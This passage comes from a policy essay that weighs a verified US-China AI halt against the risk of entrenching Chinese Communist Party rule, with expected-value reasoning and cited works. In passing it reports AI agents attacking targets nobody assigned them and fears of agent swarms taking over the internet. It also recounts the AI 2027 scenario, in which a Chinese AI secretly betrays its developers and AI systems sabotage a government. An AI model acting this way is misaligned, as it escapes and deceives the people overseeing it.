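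The same limits apply to a concession. Suppose E is 0.5 and Beijing demands an end to American broadcasts and circumvention tools. The concession would be worth making if it raised the chance of entrenchment by two percentage points, but if it raised that chance by ten, the agreement would do more harm than good.

### How far entrenched rule would extend, and for how long

The loss from entrenched rule, E, depends heavily on how many people live under it. Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone, and entrenched party rule would cost each person under it half the value of their life. If party rule affected only China, which has about 17% of the world's people, E would be about 0.085. If the party came to dominate the whole world, E would be 0.5. Many Chinese people would put their own loss far below half, while a Uyghur who had been in a detention camp might put it far above.

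How long entrenched rule would last also matters, especially to people who give weight to future generations. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that governments that try to control every part of life have two main weaknesses. Their leaders die, and the successors may change course, as Khrushchev did after Stalin and Deng Xiaoping did after Mao. Their people and officials can also see that freer countries do better.

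Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. These are one man's guesses, but his reasoning about rival countries applies to AI. An agreement that leaves both the United States and China independent would preserve an alternative to each system, whereas a race might end with one of them ruling everyone. But a treaty under which the two policed AI in every other country would be a step towards a single authority.

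The party still has both weaknesses. Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, but he is 73 and has named no successor. Chinese people can also compare their country with democracies, including Taiwan.

Advanced AI could remove the first weakness. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a ruler could hand a regime's values to AI systems, which can copy themselves exactly and need not grow old or change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that institutions run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, because the systems could keep many backups of those goals and correct any errors.

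Another philosopher, Toby Ord, counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction, only if humanity can never recover from it (*The Precipice*, 2020). A dictatorship that lasted 300 years would be terrible but would not qualify. On this view, E comes close to 1 only if entrenched rule is permanent and covers the world. Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would put E above 1 and leave almost no room for concessions.

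A verified halt would prevent anyone from building the AI systems that could make party rule permanent. It might help the party govern for longer by giving it more prestige and more power over its researchers, but its leaders would still grow old and its soldiers could still disobey. Entrenchment caused by a strict agreement would therefore probably be much less bad than the worst entrenchment that could follow a race, at least until the halt ended.

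### How much an agreement lowers the risk

The fall in p from 10% to 7% also depends on several unstated assumptions. Suppose that American and Chinese projects account for eight of the ten percentage points and everyone else for two. If both countries complied fully, the agreement would halve their eight points to four. If there is a 75% chance that they comply, and cheating removes the whole benefit, the expected fall is three points.

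At a 50% chance of compliance, p falls only to 8%. If governments and companies then neglect other precautions because they think the treaty has solved the problem, p could rise back to 9%. In that case, with E at 0.5, a two-point increase in the chance of entrenchment is already too much.

Compliance in China would depend partly on local officials, who often benefit from the companies they are supposed to police. During the 2013–2017 clean-air campaign, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. To enforce an AI treaty, Beijing might send inspectors to the laboratories and give more power to the party committees already inside technology companies. Those measures would lower p by making cheating harder, but they could raise q by increasing the party's control over the industry.

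Countries outside the agreement limit what it can achieve. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that a catastrophic failure of control would affect members and non-members alike. The paper raises this as an objection to a coalition of democracies, but a pact between two countries has the same problem. Few organisations outside the US and China can build the most advanced systems now. More could do so each year if the amount of computation required keeps falling, and a long halt would give them time to catch up.

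False confidence is the hardest of these effects to estimate. If officials played down signs that the agreement was failing, other governments might see little reason to prepare for an accident.

### Amodei's limit on slowing down

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has warned about both dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay in which he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." In June he still described cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

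By September, Amodei (2026) wanted the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had given them. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

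According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei would limit any slowdown by democracies to the length of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Beyond that point, he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead outweighs the gain in safety.

The limit may not leave enough time. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but McGuire puts the American lead at about eight months. Either the lead would have to grow or China would have to slow down too, and Amodei wants both. He supports continued restrictions on chips and writes that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports.

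These aims conflict. China's Foreign Ministry responded to the essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. Trump also rejected it, saying that calls for the government to slow AI down were part of a conspiracy that could let China pull ahead.

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei has no evidence that Chinese developers ignore the risk of losing control of AI. Shultz also notes that Amodei said in a CBS interview that the only treaty with China he thought likely was a ban on using AI to make bioterrorism weapons. Beijing would hardly need a concession on party rule to agree to such a ban.

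Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that a Chinese system would obediently help the party dominate other countries. Both could happen, but not with the same system at the same time. If a Chinese AI escaped and caused a catastrophe, that outcome should be counted under p. Counting it under q as well would exaggerate the danger of a Chinese lead. Bauschard also cites a 2025 warning that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. If so, racing to prevent Chinese dominance could increase the risk of catastrophe.

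The tradeoff also depends on which catastrophe an agreement would prevent. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A government might reasonably consider decades of entrenched one-party rule over 1.4 billion people a greater loss. A large concession on party rule would make sense only to prevent something much worse, such as a catastrophe caused by the more powerful systems Amodei expects to follow.

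### Two scenarios from the AI 2027 team

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, is a fictional forecast with two endings. In the first, the United States and China race, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the second, an American company slows down long enough to build a superintelligence it can control, and the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty. The Chinese system, which its developers failed to make loyal, secretly betrays the party in return for resources in space.

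In this second ending, pro-democracy protests spread across China around 2030. AI systems sabotage the party's attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Countries then join a world government that the United States effectively controls.

In the scenario, safety and political freedom in China do not conflict, because superintelligence prevents the catastrophe and then removes the party. But the treaty is a trap for the party, so an official who read the scenario would have good reason to refuse any AI agreement with Washington. Chinese officials can easily read it, since the website was accessible in China without special software, according to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*. The ending also leaves the world government with no independent rival, the condition under which Caplan thought lasting tyranny most likely. Kokotajlo and his colleagues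 said that they were not recommending this ending.

The team later recommended a plan in *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself too fast for people to follow. This would delay superintelligence until 2040. The team would use the extra time to make AI safe and spread its power widely, while keeping the process reversible.

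E would be lower if people could still reverse political arrangements they came to regret. This ability would be hard to preserve in China, because AI would keep changing the economy during the slowdown. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. If China changed as much, the party would no longer depend on most people as workers or taxpayers. A general strike would lose much of its force, and the party might find it easier to ignore its citizens.

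### Trading away other people's political future

Some critics would reject the whole calculation. They argue that Americans have no right to make themselves safer by bargaining away the political future of Chinese citizens, who have no vote in either government's decisions. The Human Rights Foundation's warning against mistaking silence in China for consent also applies to a concession on party rule.

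In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick compared direct questions with list experiments, which hide each person's answer. More than 90% of respondents supported the party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in the list experiments, and the researchers thought even that might be too high. Tens or hundreds of millions of people may therefore oppose the party without saying so.

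The usual reply is that a catastrophe would harm Chinese citizens too. The Carnegie Endowment says a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen could be misused to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. If AI killed everyone, about one in six of the dead would be Chinese. Refusing an agreement would also impose a risk on Chinese citizens without their consent, since nobody asked them whether they wanted an AI race.

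This reply shows that Chinese citizens could gain from an agreement, but not that they would accept every concession an American might offer. The formula also works for one person at a time. If entrenched rule would halve the value of life for a woman in Chengdu, her E is 0.5, and she should want the agreement only while q stays below about 35.5%. An American whom Chinese party rule doesn't affect has an E close to zero and would accept almost any increase in q. For the world as a whole, with E at 0.1, the agreement is worthwhile as long as q stays below about 61%. If q is between 35.5% and 61%, the world would gain from the agreement but she would lose.

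American negotiators therefore have a reason to concede too much, since people in China would suffer most of the harm. They could partly correct for this by using a Chinese citizen's value of E instead of their own. They would still have to guess that value, and Chinese exiles' views are too divided to help much.

How Washington would treat Chinese citizens also matters. Ending US broadcasts to China would only withdraw help, since the United States has no general duty to provide them. Giving Beijing the names of Chinese scientists who had reported violations would be much worse, because American officials would be helping the police punish people who had trusted them. A lower risk of catastrophe might justify ending the broadcasts but not handing over the names.

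Time limits would answer part of the objection. If Washington promised restraint for five years, Chinese citizens would lose some outside help for that time, and a later president could restore it. But long after the promise expired, the party might keep any registers and party committees it set up to enforce the agreement.
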